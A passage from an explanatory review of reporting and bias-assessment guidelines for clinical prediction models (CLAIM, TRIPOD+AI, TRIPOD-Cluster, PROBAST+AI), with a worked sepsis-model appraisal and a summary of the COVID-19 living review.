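The outcome row matters most for this model. CLAIM's detailed items on annotators suit studies in which radiologists label what they see, but this model predicts a future outcome that nobody can label from the scan, so the important questions are about timing. Some of the cancers diagnosed a few weeks after the scan were probably already visible on it, so a high AUC could partly reflect detection instead of prediction. Some women also move away or die of other causes before the five years are up, and the expanded TRIPOD+AI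 checklist has authors explain how they accounted for this.

CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI have different requirements for sample size. Park and Suh (2024), in *Reporting Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Studies in Healthcare*, argue that calculating a training sample in advance does not suit modern deep learning well, partly because teams often start from a network that others have trained on different images. They prefer CLAIM's narrower requirement. But TRIPOD+AI does not require a formula, and a team can meet item 10 with a reasoned argument that its data were sufficient.

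Park and Suh write that researchers generally consider CLAIM the most effective guideline for AI in radiology. That is reasonable for a model that finds something on a scan. TRIPOD+AI is the better starting point for a model that predicts future outcomes, and CLAIM's items on scanners, image processing and training can supplement it. Both guidelines have little on how a radiologist should act on a model's result, which Park and Suh consider a gap.

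### TRIPOD-Cluster: when the hospitals differ

Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another more than they resemble patients elsewhere, because they live in the same area and the same staff treat them and record their data. Statisticians call such groups clusters. A cluster can also be a region, a general practice or one of several studies whose data researchers have combined. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents TRIPOD-Cluster, a checklist for studies that develop or validate prediction models on such data. Its examples range from 11 combined studies of brain injury to a heart disease model built on about 10.5 million patients from 1,309 general practices.

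A paper that reports only combined results from several hospitals can hide a model's errors at each one. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of death of 10% at each of two hospitals with 1,000 patients. If 50 patients die at hospital A and 150 at hospital B, the model doubles the risk at A and understates it by a third at B. Across both hospitals, however, it predicted 200 deaths and 200 occurred, so its average calibration looks perfect.

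TRIPOD-Cluster has 19 main items, with ten new subitems compared with TRIPOD 2015. Authors have to describe how they found and obtained each dataset, how they made definitions consistent across clusters, and how they judged the risk of bias in each dataset. They also have to report patient characteristics, numbers of events and missing data by source, because a predictor that one hospital never recorded is a different problem from one that is missing for a few patients everywhere. Finally, they have to report performance for each cluster and overall, with uncertainty intervals, and how much it varied between clusters.

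They also explain how they handled differences in the model itself. One option is a random effects model, which for a single predictor x looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (a + u_k) + (b + v_k) x

Here p is a patient's risk, a and b are the average intercept and average predictor effect, and u_k and v_k are hospital k's departures from those averages. If the u_k vary widely, hospitals have different baseline risks even for similar patients, and a new hospital should probably adjust the intercept before using the model. If the v_k vary, the predictor's effect differs between hospitals, which is harder to fix.

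TRIPOD+AI has two subitems on this subject, 12d and 23b, and both refer authors to TRIPOD-Cluster. Item 23b applies only "if examined", so a team that never compared its hospitals can skip it. TRIPOD-Cluster predates TRIPOD+AI, and its item on presenting the final model specifies regression coefficients, which makes little sense for a neural network. A team that trains a neural network across several hospitals therefore needs both checklists.

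The sites of a federation are clusters in this sense, and each can calculate the model's performance on its own patients without sharing their records. But neither checklist has an item on how sites exchange updates, how much weight each site gets, or what happens when a site drops out of a round.

### How reviewers score adherence

TRIPOD's developers, unlike CLAIM's, have endorsed a score for adherence. In 2019, members of the group published a form for measuring how completely a paper follows the checklist, and *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) updates it. The new tool divides the guideline into 37 main items and 136 adherence elements, each a specific piece of information. It has separate versions for papers that develop a model, evaluate one or do both, and some of the scoring is automatic. It is meant to let reviewers compare adherence across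 fields and over time.

Under the 2019 method, an item normally scores 1 if the paper reports every applicable element, and 0 otherwise. The total is the number of items that score 1 divided by the number that apply. If a paper has an 80% chance of reporting each element, independently of the others, an item with four elements has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of scoring 1. A paper that reports most of the information can therefore still get a low total if it leaves something out of most items. *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases*, a review of 92 studies, objects that the abstract item in the 2015 list has 12 parts, and that nobody has established what total would be acceptable.

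Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, applied the strict rule to 53 studies. The 31 that used conventional regression averaged 38.1% on TRIPOD 2015, and the 22 that used machine learning averaged 28.4% on TRIPOD+AI. None of the 53 fully justified its sample size. Only one of the machine learning studies gave enough detail for others to use its model.

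The ten-point gap is weak evidence that machine learning papers are worse, because the two groups were scored with different checklists. For example, the regression studies scored 90.3% on the source of data and the machine learning studies 22.7%, but the TRIPOD+AI item also requires a rationale and an account of representativeness. On overall interpretation, the scores were 96.8% and 0%, and the TRIPOD+AI item adds fairness. All the papers were also published before TRIPOD+AI existed. The low scores on sample size and model availability are more informative, because both checklists cover those subjects and both groups did badly.

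Other reviews report much higher totals. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) gives a mean of 60% for 28 studies of cancer patients, and *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* gives 58.9% for seven studies. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap. Both reviews rated every paper's abstract as complete, whereas Partheniadis and colleagues found no complete abstract in 53 papers. The 100% rate looks generous, given that *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* checked 522 orthopaedic surgery abstracts against only four of the 13 abstract items and found none that met all four.

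Reviewers also differ on when an item applies. Partheniadis and colleagues treated health inequalities (item 3c) as not applicable to any of their machine learning studies, but the incontinence review marked down all seven of its papers for omitting them. The class imbalance item was considered applicable to one covid-19 paper, which reported it, so the item scored 100%. The sexual health review counted all 28 of its papers, and the item scored 25%. Totals from different reviews will be hard to compare until reviewers use the same tool and apply it in the same way.

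There is little sign yet that the new guideline has changed what authors report. In the orthopaedic study, 32.7% of abstracts gave both the number of participants and the number of outcome events before the guideline was published in April 2024, and 39.9% did in the 18 months after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Abstracts are a limited test, and many of the later papers must have been under way before the guideline appeared.

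### Which checklist, and are there too many?

The choice depends mainly on what the study did.

| Guideline | Latest version | Type of study |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | 2024 | Developing or testing AI on medical images |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Developing or evaluating a clinical prediction model, by regression or machine learning |
| TRIPOD-Cluster | 2023 | The same, with data from several hospitals, regions or studies |
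| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Developing, adapting or evaluating a large language model in healthcare |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Measuring the diagnostic accuracy of an AI test |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Small, early trials of an AI decision aid with real users |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomised trials of an AI intervention |
| REFINE | 2026 | Foundation models and large language models in medicine, including imaging |

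In *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies*, Klement and El Emam (2023) complain of guideline "inflation". They say that authors do not know which guideline to use, editors cannot enforce one consistently, and the guidelines overlap only partly. They merged the contents of 17 of the better guidelines on machine learning into 37 items and found that none of the 17 covered every item.

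The usual argument for separate reporting guidelines is that study designs differ. A randomised trial has to report how it assigned patients and what doctors did with the model's output, but neither item applies to a study that tests a model on old records. Merging CONSORT-AI with TRIPOD+AI would produce a long checklist with many items marked "not applicable". This argument is convincing for guidelines that cover successive stages of a model's evaluation, from development to early use to a trial.

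Reporting guidelines that cover the same stage can overlap. TRIPOD-LLM and REFINE both apply to a study that evaluates a language model on medical text. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, by Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, describes a panel that included several of CLAIM's developers, so the overlap did not arise because separate fields were unaware of each other. A team that trains a neural network on scans from several hospitals could reasonably fill in CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-Cluster. The team would then have 90 main items to complete and would describe its missing data three times.

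Merging checklists can also increase the number in use. Klement and El Emam's consolidated checklist, now called CREMLS, did not replace its sources, and *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* assesses papers against both CREMLS and TRIPOD+AI. TRIPOD+AI was better able to replace its predecessor because its developers owned the earlier list and could withdraw it. *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (2026) proposes five questions for readers who need a quick first judgement.

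## PROBAST and PROBAST+AI: how reviewers judge risk of bias

Systematic reviewers often use PROBAST (Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool) to decide whether to believe the AUC a paper reports. Wolff, Moons and colleagues presented the first version in *PROBAST* (2019), after seven Delphi rounds with about 40 experts, workshops in five successive years and trials by more than 30 review teams. The tool covers studies that develop, validate or update a model for estimating an individual's risk, but not studies that only look for risk factors or trials of whether using a model improves care. A longer companion paper, *PROBAST* explanation and elaboration (2019), gives the reasoning behind each of the tool's questions, with published examples.

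### The 2019 version

An assessment has four steps. Reviewers first write down their own question, including the patients, the outcome and the moment of prediction. They then classify the study as development, validation or both, because some signalling questions apply only to development. Next they rate four domains, and finally they combine those ratings into an overall judgement. They repeat the last two steps for each development and each validation of every model in the paper.

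The 20 signalling questions are spread unevenly. Two concern the participants: the source of the data, and whom the team included or left out. Three concern the predictors: whether staff defined and measured them the same way for everyone, whether they did so without knowing the outcome, and whether the values would be available when doctors want to use the model.

Six questions are about the outcome. Reviewers check how the team determined it and whether its definition was standard, excluded the predictors, and was the same for every patient. They also check whether the people who judged the outcome knew the predictor values, and whether the time between measuring the predictors and determining the outcome was appropriate.

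The remaining nine questions are about the analysis. They cover the number of participants with the outcome, how continuous predictors were handled, participants left out of the analysis, missing values, how predictors were selected, complications such as censoring (when follow-up ends before the outcome could occur), performance measures, overfitting, and whether the published model matches the analysis behind it.

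Reviewers answer each question "yes," "probably yes," "probably no," "no" or "no information." The developers worded every question so that "yes" is the good answer.

### From answers to ratings

Reviewers use judgment rather than a formula to turn the answers into a domain rating of low, high or unclear risk. A "no" marks a possible source of bias, and they have to decide whether it matters in this study. For example, one question is whether the outcome was determined without knowledge of the predictors. If the outcome is death and the clerk who recorded it had seen the patients' blood pressure, the answer is "no", but the domain can still be low risk because the clerk's knowledge cannot change who died. If the outcome is pneumonia and a radiologist decided doubtful cases after reading the same blood results that the model uses, the same "no" is serious, because those results may have influenced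 the diagnosis. Reviewers write down their reasons so that others can disagree with them.

Reviewers rate the overall risk of bias as low only if all four domains are low, and as high if any domain is high. They rate it as unclear if at least one domain is unclear and the rest are low.

Some reviewers apply the strict rule within domains too. *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension* (2026), a review of existing models, rated a domain as high risk if any answer in it was "no" or "probably no". Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recommend the same in a Chinese guide to the new version of the tool, but allow exceptions for special reasons. The strict rule is easier to apply consistently, but it treats the clerk and the radiologist alike. It also puts more studies in the "high" category, which makes the rating less useful for telling them apart.

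Under the 2019 PROBAST rules, reviewers should consider rating a model without external validation as high risk overall, even if all four domains are low risk, unless the team developed it on a very large dataset and did some form of internal validation. In PROBAST+AI, the lack of external validation can make the analysis domain high risk, and reviewers may change the overall rating to low under the same two conditions if the other domains are sound. The exception makes sense because a large dataset leaves little room for overfitting, and internal validation measures any that remains. The articles presenting the two versions give no number for "large", so reviewers have to decide for themselves.

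Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited empirical evidence about which flaws cause the most bias. The tool therefore does not weight its questions, and a "high" rating gives readers reason to distrust an AUC without estimating how wrong it is.

### Why the developers revised it

Two of the 2019 questions assume that the model is a regression. One is whether the team avoided choosing predictors by testing them one at a time, and the other is whether the weights in the final model match the reported analysis. Random forests (many decision trees whose predictions are combined) and neural networks usually involve neither step, so reviewers had to decide for themselves how to answer. The tool also had no question about class balancing, which machine learning teams often use and, according to Moons and colleagues, often use wrongly. Meanwhile, statisticians had published better methods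 for calculating sample sizes, and evidence was growing that some models perform worse for certain groups of patients.

In October 2020 the developers surveyed more than 50 people who had applied PROBAST in a large review of covid-19 models. Their suggestions led to 26 candidate questions, which the developers sent to a Delphi panel.

| Stage | Date | Invited | Took part | Questions under discussion |
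|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | July–September 2021 | 201 | 95 | 26 |
| Round 2 | January–March 2023 | 294 | 144 | 21 on development, 22 on evaluation |
| Round 3 | May–July 2023 | 299 | 131 | 18 on development, 19 on evaluation |
| Consensus meeting | October 2023 | 29 | 26 | 16 on development, 18 on evaluation |

The organisers made the biggest change between the first two rounds, when they separated development from evaluation. They also recruited more experts in AI and fairness for the second round. Fewer than half of those invited answered each survey, and the organisers found some of the panel through social media and personal recommendations, so the panel was not a random sample of the field. At the meeting, participants discussed and voted on only ten questions, all new or reworded since the third round.

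PROBAST+AI came out in March 2025 and replaces the 2019 version, although the 2019 companion paper remains its main background document. Zou and colleagues, who had no part in developing the tool, compared the two versions question by question. The new version drops the two questions on regression, merges three overlapping questions on the outcome's definition into one, and splits the question on data sources into one on the source and one on the study design. It adds questions on preprocessing, class balancing, data leakage, resampling, and evaluation that uses only the development data.

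### Quality of the model, bias in its results

The 2019 definition of risk of bias covered both distorted estimates of a model's performance and a model that is inadequate for its purpose. PROBAST+AI separates these problems by having assessors judge the *quality* of a model's development and the *risk of bias* in its evaluation.

Moons and colleagues argue that bias requires a true value that an estimate can differ from. For an AUC, this is the AUC the model would achieve in its target population. The process of building a model has no such value, so it can be good or poor but not biased. They compare a model to a medical device. A company designs the device once, but others can test it many times, and a bad design does not make those tests wrong.

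For example, suppose a team builds a model on 150 patients, 15 of whom had the outcome, and tries 40 predictors. The model is almost certainly overfitted, and assessors should have high concern about its quality. Another team then tests the unchanged model on 20,000 patients from the population it was meant for, handles missing values properly and reports a C statistic of 0.61. This evaluation has a low risk of bias, so readers can trust the figure, which is too low to justify using the model. A single rating for both studies would either discredit the sound evaluation or hide the model's poor quality.

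Conversely, a team may build a model carefully on a large sample but then test it only on patients with obvious disease. This makes the model's performance look better than it is, so the test can't show whether the model is good.

Assessors rate concern about the quality of model development as low, high or unclear, so "low" means good quality. Even when a study only develops a model, they usually have to complete both the development and evaluation parts, because such studies nearly always report some measure of performance. A paper that develops three models and tests each both internally and externally needs three development assessments and six evaluation assessments, although assessors can copy many of the answers from one to the next.

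### Participants, predictors and outcome

Both parts of PROBAST+AI have the same 11 questions in the first three domains. If a team developed and tested its model on the same hospital's records, the answers will usually match across the two parts. If the test data came from elsewhere, assessors must answer the questions again for that data. They can now answer "not applicable". The examples in the table mostly follow Zou and colleagues' guidance.

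| No. | What assessors judge | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Appropriate data source | Nobody can trace where the records came from |
| 1.2 | Appropriate study design | The team oversampled patients with the disease and did not reweight them |
| 1.3 | Representative participants | The team left out patients who were hard to diagnose |
| 2.1 | Same definition and measurement of predictors for everyone | Two wards used different cut-offs for fever |
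| 2.2 | Same preprocessing for everyone | The team standardised scans from only one of its machines |
| 2.3 | Predictors measured without knowledge of the outcome | A doctor graded old scans knowing who had died |
| 2.4 | Predictors available when the model is meant to be used | A model for the day of admission uses discharge codes |
| 3.1 | Appropriate outcome definition and assessment | The team chose a cut-off that suited its data |
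| 3.2 | Same outcome definition and assessment for everyone | Only patients with a positive first test had the definitive one |
| 3.3 | Outcome judged without knowledge of the predictors | A predictor is part of the outcome's definition |
| 3.4 | Appropriate time between predictors and outcome | Follow-up was too short for the disease to appear |

Question 2.4 catches the diagnosis codes that inflated the fictional hospital's AUC. It also matters in fertility research. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review that used PROBAST+AI, excluded from its pooled AUC the models that relied on information recorded after a pregnancy test. A positive test makes a live birth much more likely, but a couple deciding whether to start treatment doesn't have a test result yet.

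Question 1.2 is harder to apply. Zou and colleagues write that assessors will usually answer "no" or "probably no" for routine medical records, because they weren't collected to develop a prediction model. Moons and colleagues also want closer scrutiny of such data, but their rules allow an assessor to conclude that the records were good enough. If a "no" or "probably no" always made the domain high risk, most models built on electronic records would be rated high risk before an assessor reached the analysis.

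Reviewers also rate each of these domains for applicability, without signalling questions. Data from a randomised trial, for instance, may be carefully collected but less applicable because they come from a narrow group of patients with short follow-up.

Reviewers judge fairness throughout the assessment rather than in a separate domain. They mark a study down under question 1.3 if it leaves out a group of patients, and under question 3.4 if it measures the outcome later in one group than in another. If the test data include few patients from a group, the overall AUC may be accurate but still mislead doctors who treat that group. Moons and colleagues caution that reviewers cannot find every such problem by examining a study, and that the final test of fairness comes when hospitals use the model.

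### Sample size and overfitting

The fourth domain, analysis, has five questions on development and seven on evaluation. Two development questions are about overfitting: whether the sample was large enough (4.1) and whether the team used methods to limit overfitting (4.5). If the sample is too small, the model's parameters are imprecise and its predictions unstable, as *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) explains.

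The traditional rule is to have at least ten patients with the outcome for every candidate predictor. Researchers often misapply it by counting only the predictors that survived into the final model. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* (2021) points out a more basic defect, which is that the rule ignores how common the outcome is and how strongly the predictors are related to it. Riley and other statisticians have since published criteria that take both into account. One of them is

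n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here n is the number of patients, P is the number of candidate parameters, and R² is the Cox–Snell measure of how much of the variation in the outcome the model is expected to explain. S is the shrinkage factor, usually set at 0.9 so that correcting for overfitting should shrink the predictors' effects by no more than about 10%.

*Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* (2026) applied these criteria to its own data after the fact. The study had 500 patients, 111 of them with complicated appendicitis, and 50 candidate predictors. With an R² of 0.25, the criteria required a minimum of about 1,540 patients, including about 340 with the outcome, which is about three times what the study had. The old rule would have required 500 patients with the outcome, which is too strict here. But with weaker predictors and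 an R² of 0.05, the criteria would require about 8,750 patients, including more than 1,900 with the outcome, while the old rule would still require only 500 such patients.

Neural networks and tree-based models are harder to assess because their effective parameters are difficult to count. Zou and colleagues note that these models may need very large samples. Penalising complexity, which shrinks the effects of weak predictors, helps with any type of model but cannot make up for a severe shortage of data. The appendicitis team used this kind of penalty and still described its sample as limited.

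Question 4.2 in the evaluation part covers the size of the test set. The CHARMS checklist for systematic reviewers, in *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* (2014), mentions a suggested minimum of 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Question 4.2 fits awkwardly in a rating of bias because a small test set causes imprecision rather than bias.

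The remaining development question, 4.2, covers how the team handled predictors. Splitting patients into those over and under 65 discards most of the information in their ages, so the model treats a 66-year-old like a 90-year-old. If the team tried several cut-offs and kept the one that gave the highest AUC, it also overfitted the model.

### Missing data

Question 4.3, in both parts, covers missing and censored data. Studies that fail it have usually dropped every patient with a missing value. Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so patients with complete records tend to be sicker than the rest.

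On a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 92 develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors measured lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, in 400 patients, and 80 of them developed sepsis. Among the other 600, only 12 did. A model built only on the records with lactate measurements predicts an average risk of 20%, but the average on the ward is 9.2%. If the team also tests the model only on records with lactate measurements, its predictions will look well calibrated. The AUC could be too high or too low, since the omitted patients include many who are obviously well and easy to classify.

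Zou and colleagues accept several ways to handle missing data, including multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and carries the uncertainty into the results. For testing a model, the best method may be the one the hospital will use in practice when a value is missing. If a second hospital never records one of the predictors, deleting that predictor from the model puts the evaluation at high risk of bias, because the team is no longer testing the model it developed.

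Papers often don't say whether the team excluded patients with missing values. In that case, Zou and colleagues recommend that assessors answer "no" or "probably no" rather than "no information", because most modelling methods automatically drop incomplete records.

### Class balancing

Balancing a rare outcome inflates predicted risks, so in question 4.4 of the development part, reviewers judge whether the team recalibrated the model afterwards, for example by re-estimating its intercept. Even if the answer is "yes", the predicted risks may still be too high. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) tested common balancing methods on a range of published prediction tasks and found that the models systematically overestimated risk and that standard recalibration did not fully correct this.

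Question 4.4 in the evaluation part is whether the team tested the model on data with the original balance of outcomes. Rebalancing the test data can greatly change the share of alarms that are right. For example, a model might detect 80% of deaths and correctly clear 90% of survivors. Among 1,000 patients of whom 30 die, it would flag 24 who die and 97 who survive, so about 20% of its alarms would be right. In a test set with 500 deaths and 500 survivors, it would flag 400 who die and 50 who survive, so about 89% would be right. The IVF review marks results from rebalanced or synthetic test data in its main chart so that readers can discount them.

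Balancing can also cause leakage. Instead of discarding survivors, the fictional hospital's analysts might copy the record of each of the 300 deaths about 32 times. If they then split the rows at random into training and test data, almost every patient who died will be in both, and the model can get a high AUC because the test data contains copies of rows it was trained on.

### Leakage and resampling

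The next two evaluation questions apply only to internal validation. For question 4.5, assessors look for evidence that a team avoided leakage if it split its data. They check that no patient is on both sides of the split and that the team did not use the test data to choose the model's settings. Label leakage, such as that from the fictional hospital's diagnosis codes, comes under question 2.4.

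Question 4.6 covers bootstrapping and cross-validation. In cross-validation, a team divides its data into, say, ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test data. The team has to repeat every development step each time, including filling in missing values, selecting predictors and tuning. Otherwise, information from the test part influences the model before it is tested.

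In an extreme case, a team has 100 patients and 1,000 predictors, all of them random noise. It picks the ten predictors most strongly associated with the outcome in all 100 patients, and only then runs ten-fold cross-validation on a model that uses them. The AUC will be well above 0.5, although the model cannot predict anything, because the team chose the predictors using data that included the patients it later tests them on. If the team selects the predictors afresh within each round, using only the nine training parts, the AUC will be around 0.5.

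Reviewers normally answer "no" to evaluation question 4.1 when a study did no validation and reported only apparent performance. The domain can still be rated low risk if the model is simple and the sample is very large, because apparent performance is then close to true performance.

### Performance measures

Question 4.7 is whether the team evaluated performance appropriately, for example on calibration, discrimination and net benefit. According to Zou and colleagues, a study needs both discrimination and calibration for a "yes", and should ideally add net benefit. Sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold are not enough. The team should assess calibration with a plot, because a statistical test alone doesn't show at which predicted risks the model is miscalibrated.

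Net benefit measures whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than harm:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

The threshold p is the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who treats for sepsis at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. If 60 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and a model flags 150 patients at this threshold, including 50 with sepsis, its net benefit is 0.05 − 0.1/9, or 0.039. Treating everyone would give −0.044, and treating nobody would give 0.

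If the same model overstated every risk but still ranked the patients in the same order, its AUC would not change. It would flag 600 patients, including 58 with sepsis, and its net benefit would fall to −0.002, so the hospital would do slightly better with no model.

Unlike the other faults in this domain, a missing calibration plot doesn't distort the AUC, but it leaves readers unable to see whether predicted risks match observed outcome rates. The study gets the same "high" rating as one whose AUC is inflated by leakage, so anyone using PROBAST+AI ratings needs to read the reasons for them as well.

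### Rating a sepsis model from one hospital

An invented paper describes a model for adults admitted to a general ward. Twelve hours after admission, the model estimates the patient's probability of sepsis in the next 48 hours. The team took five years of electronic records from one hospital and found 8,000 eligible patients. It excluded 2,000 who had no lactate measurement, which left 6,000, of whom 240 (4%) developed sepsis. The candidate predictors all came from the first 12 hours. They included vital signs, blood results and age, and had 60 parameters in total.

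The team randomly assigned 4,800 patients to training and 1,200 to testing. In the training data only, it copied the records of patients with sepsis until they made up half of the data. It trained 30 versions of a tree-based model with limits on tree size, and reported the version with the highest AUC in the test data, 0.88. It also reported sensitivity, but not calibration. According to the paper, "Clinicians confirmed all cases of sepsis".

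The assessor is a systematic reviewer whose question is about adults on general wards. Most of the answers in the first three domains are "yes" or "probably yes". These are the ones that decide the rating:

| Part | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.2 Study design | Probably no | Routine records, not collected for a prediction study |
| Both | 2.4 Predictors available | Yes | All recorded in the first 12 hours |
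| Both | 3.3 Outcome judged without predictors | No information | The paper does not say what the clinicians had seen |
| Development | 4.1 Sample size | No | 192 patients with sepsis for 60 parameters |
| Development | 4.3 Missing data | No | Excluded a quarter of eligible patients |
| Development | 4.4 Recalibration | No | Balanced the data and did not correct the probabilities |
| Development | 4.5 Overfitting | Probably no | Limited the trees, but had too little data |
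| Evaluation | 4.1 More than apparent performance | Yes | Used separate test patients |
| Evaluation | 4.2 Sample size | No | 48 patients with sepsis |
| Evaluation | 4.3 Missing data | No | Tested only patients with a lactate result |
| Evaluation | 4.4 Original balance | Yes | Left the test data unbalanced |
| Evaluation | 4.5 Leakage avoided | No | Chose the best of 30 versions on the test data |
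| Evaluation | 4.6 Steps repeated in resampling | Not applicable | Did no resampling |
| Evaluation | 4.7 Performance measures | No | Reported no calibration |

The assessor rates the participants domain as low risk despite the "probably no", because the team considered every eligible adult over a five-year period and the hospital would run the model on the same kind of records. A reviewer who applied the strict rule would rate it as high risk. The predictors domain is low risk. The risk in the outcome domain is unclear because the clinicians may have used the lactate result to decide who had sepsis. If they did, lactate would predict sepsis partly by definition, and the AUC would be too high.

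The analysis domain is high risk in both parts. With an R² of 0.05, the sample size formula gives about 10,500 patients, including 420 with sepsis, and a tree-based model could need more. The test set is so small that the 95% confidence interval around the AUC runs from roughly 0.82 to 0.94, and that some of the 30 versions will do well on it by luck. The team chose the version that scored best, and readers can't tell from the paper how far its AUC would fall in new patients.

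| Domain | Concern about quality of development | Risk of bias in evaluation | Concern about applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | Low | Low | Low |
| Predictors | Low | Low | Low |
| Outcome | Unclear | Unclear | Low |
| Analysis | High | High | Not rated |
| **Overall** | **High** | **High** | **Low** |

The exception for models without external validation doesn't apply, because the dataset is not large and the internal validation was faulty. A reviewer interested in emergency departments would give the same ratings for quality and bias but have high concern about applicability, because patients there have not been in hospital for 12 hours.

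The team could fix much of this without collecting new data. It could use imputation to keep the 2,000 excluded patients, drop the balancing, repeat every step in each bootstrap sample, and publish a calibration plot. It could also find out what the clinicians had seen. But it would still have too few patients with sepsis for 60 parameters, so it should start with a much shorter list of predictors.

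A larger dataset does not guarantee a better rating. Zou and colleagues assessed a model that predicts severe sepsis up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers used a sample of 489,850 from hundreds of US hospitals and an external test set of 13,581 from another hospital. Zou and colleagues still rated the model's development as low quality and both its internal and external validation as high risk of bias. In the analysis domain, they answered "no" only once, because calibration results were missing. They answered "not applicable" to the question on resampling, although they had noted that the developers used ten-fold cross-validation, which is a form of resampling.

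A calibration plot for each test could have changed that analysis domain from high to low risk. The overall rating would still have been high, because Zou and colleagues also answered "probably no" on study design and applied the strict rule to it. They gave that answer because the developers had used existing records, as the developers of most hospital prediction models do.

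## The COVID-19 reviews: CLAIM and PROBAST applied to pandemic models

In early 2020, researchers began publishing large numbers of models to diagnose covid-19 or predict who would die of it. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues applied PROBAST to models of every kind in their systematic review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), which they kept updating for two years. Michael Roberts and colleagues at the University of Cambridge systematically reviewed machine learning on chest X-rays and CT scans for *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2021). They used CLAIM to screen the deep learning papers, and applied PROBAST to the papers that passed screening.

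### The living review

A living review is one that its authors update as new studies appear. The *BMJ* published the first version of this one on 7 April 2020.

| Version | Searched up to | Studies | Models and validations | At low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 March 2020 | 27 | 31 | None |
| Update 1 | 7 April 2020 | 51 | 66 | None |
| Update 3 | 1 July 2020 | 169 | 232 | None |
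| Update 4 (final) | 17 February 2021 | 412 | 731 | 29 of the 606 on prognosis |

In the first update, Wynants and colleagues list a model of severe disease in children that had a perfect F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct). Its developers tested it only on the 105 patients used to build it, eight of whom had severe disease. The reviewers recommended none of the 66 models for use.

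The final version has 731 entries but fewer distinct models, because some entries are external validations and several teams sometimes tested the same model. Of the entries, 125 were diagnostic models, 75 of them based on medical images. COVID-19 tests had become widely available by then, so the final analysis covers only the 606 entries on prognosis. These are 381 new models and 225 external validations of existing ones.

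Two reviewers independently extracted the data for each study, using a form based on PROBAST and the CHARMS checklist. They discussed disagreements, and one of two senior members settled those that remained. If a paper reported performance in several ways, the reviewers took the figure from the strongest form of validation.

### Why 90% were at high risk

Of the 606 entries, Wynants and colleagues rated 545 (90%) as high risk, 32 as unclear and 29 as low. The analysis domain was responsible for most of the high ratings:

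| Domain | High | Unclear | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 115 | 384 |
| Predictors | 27 | 193 | 386 |
| Outcome | 106 | 147 | 353 |
| Analysis | 530 | 42 | 34 |

The most common fault was a sample that was too small (67% of entries). The median development sample had 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome. Incomplete or unsuitable performance measures came next (56%), followed by poor handling of missing data (48%) and failure to account for overfitting (41%). Only 26% of entries had a calibration plot, and 16% had no validation.

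A quarter of the entries were at low risk of bias in every domain except analysis. Wynants and colleagues conclude that better statistics could have avoided the problems in these. Better statistics could have fixed a missing calibration plot or the exclusion of patients with incomplete records, but could not have raised the number of deaths in a dataset from 74 to 500. Teams with so few deaths would often have done more good by testing an existing model, as the reviewers also recommend.

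Early in the pandemic, a particularly common fault was to leave out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. There were often many of them. Suppose a hospital has admitted 200 people, of whom 60 have gone home, 20 have died and 120 are still on the ward. Leaving out the 120 gives a death rate of 20 in 80, or 25%. If 12 of the 120 die later, the real rate is 32 in 200, or 16%, so a model built on the other 80 patients overstates the average risk by more than half. Methods for censored data would keep all 200 in the analysis.

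Models for the general population had much larger samples, but eight of the 13 predicted a proxy outcome, such as admission for influenza or another type of pneumonia, because their developers had too few records of covid-19. Such a model may predict covid-19 risk poorly even if it accurately ranks people by their risk of ordinary pneumonia.

Of the external validations, 10% were at low risk of bias, compared with 2% of the new models. But all 22 low-risk validations came from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre. The seven low-risk new models came from four papers, so the 29 low-risk entries came from only five of the 310 studies on prognosis.

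The C statistics in the 22 low-risk validations ranged from 0.56 to 0.78, whereas the median across all the models for patients with covid-19 was 0.81. This gap may not be a reliable measure of how much bias inflated the published figures, because the 22 results all come from the same small group of patients, who may have been harder to tell apart than patients elsewhere.

### The eight models that reviewers singled out

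Wynants and colleagues identified eight models with adequate performance in a study at low risk of bias.

| Model | Intended for | Predicts | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCovid (four models) | General population of the UK, men and women separately | Hospital admission and death with covid-19 | Understated the risk of high-risk people until recalibrated |
| PRIEST | Emergency departments | Death or organ support within 30 days | Nobody had checked whether calibration varied between centres |
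| ISARIC 4C Deterioration | Patients in hospital | Ventilatory support, critical care or death | Calibration varied between regions |
| Carr | Patients in hospital | Intensive care or death | Calibration varied between settings |
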